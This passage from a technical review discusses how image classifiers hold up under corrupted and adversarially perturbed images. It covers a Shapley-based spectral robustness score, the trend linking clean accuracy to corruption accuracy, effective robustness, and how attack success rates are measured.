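Luo's spectral robustness score divides the frequencies into $M$ bands and treats them as players in a cooperative game. The value $v(S)$ describes how much the network's prediction benefits when the image contains the bands in $S$. The importance of band $i$ is its Shapley value, the average contribution it makes when it joins the others in every possible order:

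$$\psi_i=\sum_{S\not\ni i}\frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\big[v(S\cup\{i\})-v(S)\big]$$

The score then reduces the importance of all the bands to a single number.

The reasoning behind the measure is that natural images have most of their energy at low frequencies. Added noise can easily drown out the weak high-frequency bands, so a network that depends on them should be fragile. Luo reports that the score correlates with published mean corruption errors and with errors under adversarial attack.

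The score measures which frequencies a network relies on and is calculated without its parameter count. A network could therefore grow and make fewer mistakes on corrupted images while relying on the same frequencies. If the score stayed flat as models grew, that would count against the idea that size changes how a network processes images, but not against the weak form of the claim. The score may also suit some corruptions better than others. Fog and reduced contrast mostly damage low frequencies, so relying on broad shapes protects less against them.

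### Does robustness arrive by default?

The case for waiting rests on the trend between clean accuracy and accuracy on altered images. Where the trend holds, any method that raises clean accuracy also raises accuracy on altered images, and the model with the best clean accuracy is usually the best on altered images too. Among the 57 networks, clean accuracy accounts for 94% of the variation in corruption accuracy on logit axes. The case is stronger because Taori and colleagues found that most robustness methods did not help on newly collected photographs.

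Miller and colleagues draw the first part of this conclusion but reject the idea that researchers should work only on ordinary accuracy. Some changes in the test data show no linear trend, and pretraining sometimes raises a model's accuracy on the changed data above the trend line.

Targeted training greatly improves accuracy on corrupted images. In Taori and colleagues' table, ResNet-50 trained with DeepAugment and AugMix has 75.8% clean and 58.3% corruption accuracy, 14 points above the trend line for ordinary networks. An ordinary network would need about 82% clean accuracy to match it, roughly the level of EfficientNet-B4. The same ResNet-50 has no effective robustness on ImageNet-V2, so the value of targeted training depends on the kind of image a user expects. Some of the gain also comes from similarity between the training augmentations and the test corruptions, since this training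 kept only about half of its advantage on the unfamiliar corruptions of ImageNet-C̄.

Effective robustness alone can make targeted training look better than it is. Miller and colleagues point out that a model rises above the line if it sometimes ignores the image and guesses. Suppose a network on the line has 80% clean accuracy and 53% corruption accuracy. If it is changed to guess among the 1,000 classes half the time, its accuracies fall to about 40% and 26%. The line gives only 7% corruption accuracy at 40% clean accuracy, so the damaged network appears to have 19 points of effective robustness. DeepAugment and AugMix also raise corruption accuracy itself, which is the more useful test.

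Poor training data may reverse the trend. In *Accuracy on the wrong line*, Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show that noisy data combined with nuisance features, which are irrelevant to the true label, can make accuracy on clean and shifted data move in opposite directions. They prove a lower bound on the shifted error of linear classifiers under these conditions. The large image classifiers tested so far show no such reversal on ImageNet-C, even when trained on unreliable web labels.

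#### Adversarial inputs

Improvements on corrupted images also carry over poorly to adversarial ones. Taori and colleagues attacked their models with projected gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts an image in the direction that most increases the model's error while keeping the total change small. The table gives average accuracy over four such attacks.

| Model | Clean accuracy (%) | Corruption accuracy (%) | Accuracy under attack (%) |
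|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 76.1 | 41.6 | 21.2 |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3 | 47.8 | 22.5 |
| EfficientNet-B0 | 76.5 | 43.8 | 31.1 |
| EfficientNet-B5 | 83.1 | 60.3 | 35.2 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×8d, Instagram | 82.7 | 60.8 | 30.1 |
| ResNeXt-101 32×48d, Instagram | 85.4 | 65.5 | 24.1 |
| EfficientNet-B0 with AdvProp | 77.1 | 49.9 | 44.3 |

Corruption accuracy rises with size in all three series. Accuracy under attack barely changes for the ResNets, rises by 4 points for the EfficientNets, and falls by 6 points for the Instagram ResNeXts. AdvProp, which adds adversarial examples to the training images, helps the smallest EfficientNet far more than scaling it up to B5 does.

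The attacks are mild, and Taori and colleagues ran most of them on only a tenth of the validation images. The one-point difference between the ResNets could easily be chance, but the 6-point fall for the ResNeXts is too large to be chance. Averaging over four attacks also overstates how well a model would resist an attacker who could choose the most effective one.

Robustness to noise and robustness to attacks can improve together, as Ford and colleagues predicted. In Taori and colleagues' table, training a ResNet-50 on images with Gaussian noise raises its accuracy under attack from 21.5% to 43.9%. Training on JPEG compression raises it to 38.3%, while training on fog or reduced contrast lowers it to about 17%. The connection seems to hold for fine-grained corruptions but not for ones that change the whole image smoothly.

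High accuracy under adversarial attack does not guarantee high accuracy on corrupted images. One ResNet-50 trained against adversarial attacks has about 60% accuracy under attack but only 32.4% on corrupted images, 9 points less than an ordinary ResNet-50. That is still 9 points more than the trend predicts for a model with its clean accuracy, which is only 62.4%.

#### What a falling attack success rate means

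*The Impact of Scaling Training Data on Adversarial Robustness* reports the failure rates of 36 models as "attack success rates", but none of its attacks uses a model's gradients to search for errors. The attacks include random changes, geometric masks, pasted objects and artistic renditions, so the study cannot show whether robustness to corruption protects against the kind of adversary that Taori and colleagues simulated.

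Its measure also differs from corruption error. The attack success rate is the share of initially correct answers that become wrong after the change:

$$\mathrm{ASR}=\frac{\text{correct answers that become wrong}}{\text{correct answers on clean images}}$$

A corruption's success rate counts only images that the model classified correctly before they were corrupted. This partly adjusts for clean accuracy but does not remove the trend. On the line through the 57 networks, a model with 80% clean accuracy has about 53% corruption accuracy, which gives a success rate of roughly 34%. At 88% clean accuracy the rate is about 17%, even though the model is no more robust than the trend predicts.

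In the study, the success rate fell by an average of 13.4 points per tenfold increase in parameters, which is evidence for the weak form only. The rate fell by 3.2 points per tenfold increase in training images, but model size and dataset size are correlated (0.59) across the 36 models, so neither figure isolates one cause. The study still concludes that data quality, architecture and training objective matter more than raw scale. Its best example is the largest DINOv2 model, which has the lowest average success rate, 10.3%. Two SigLIP models trained on about 155 times as many images come close but do not beat it.
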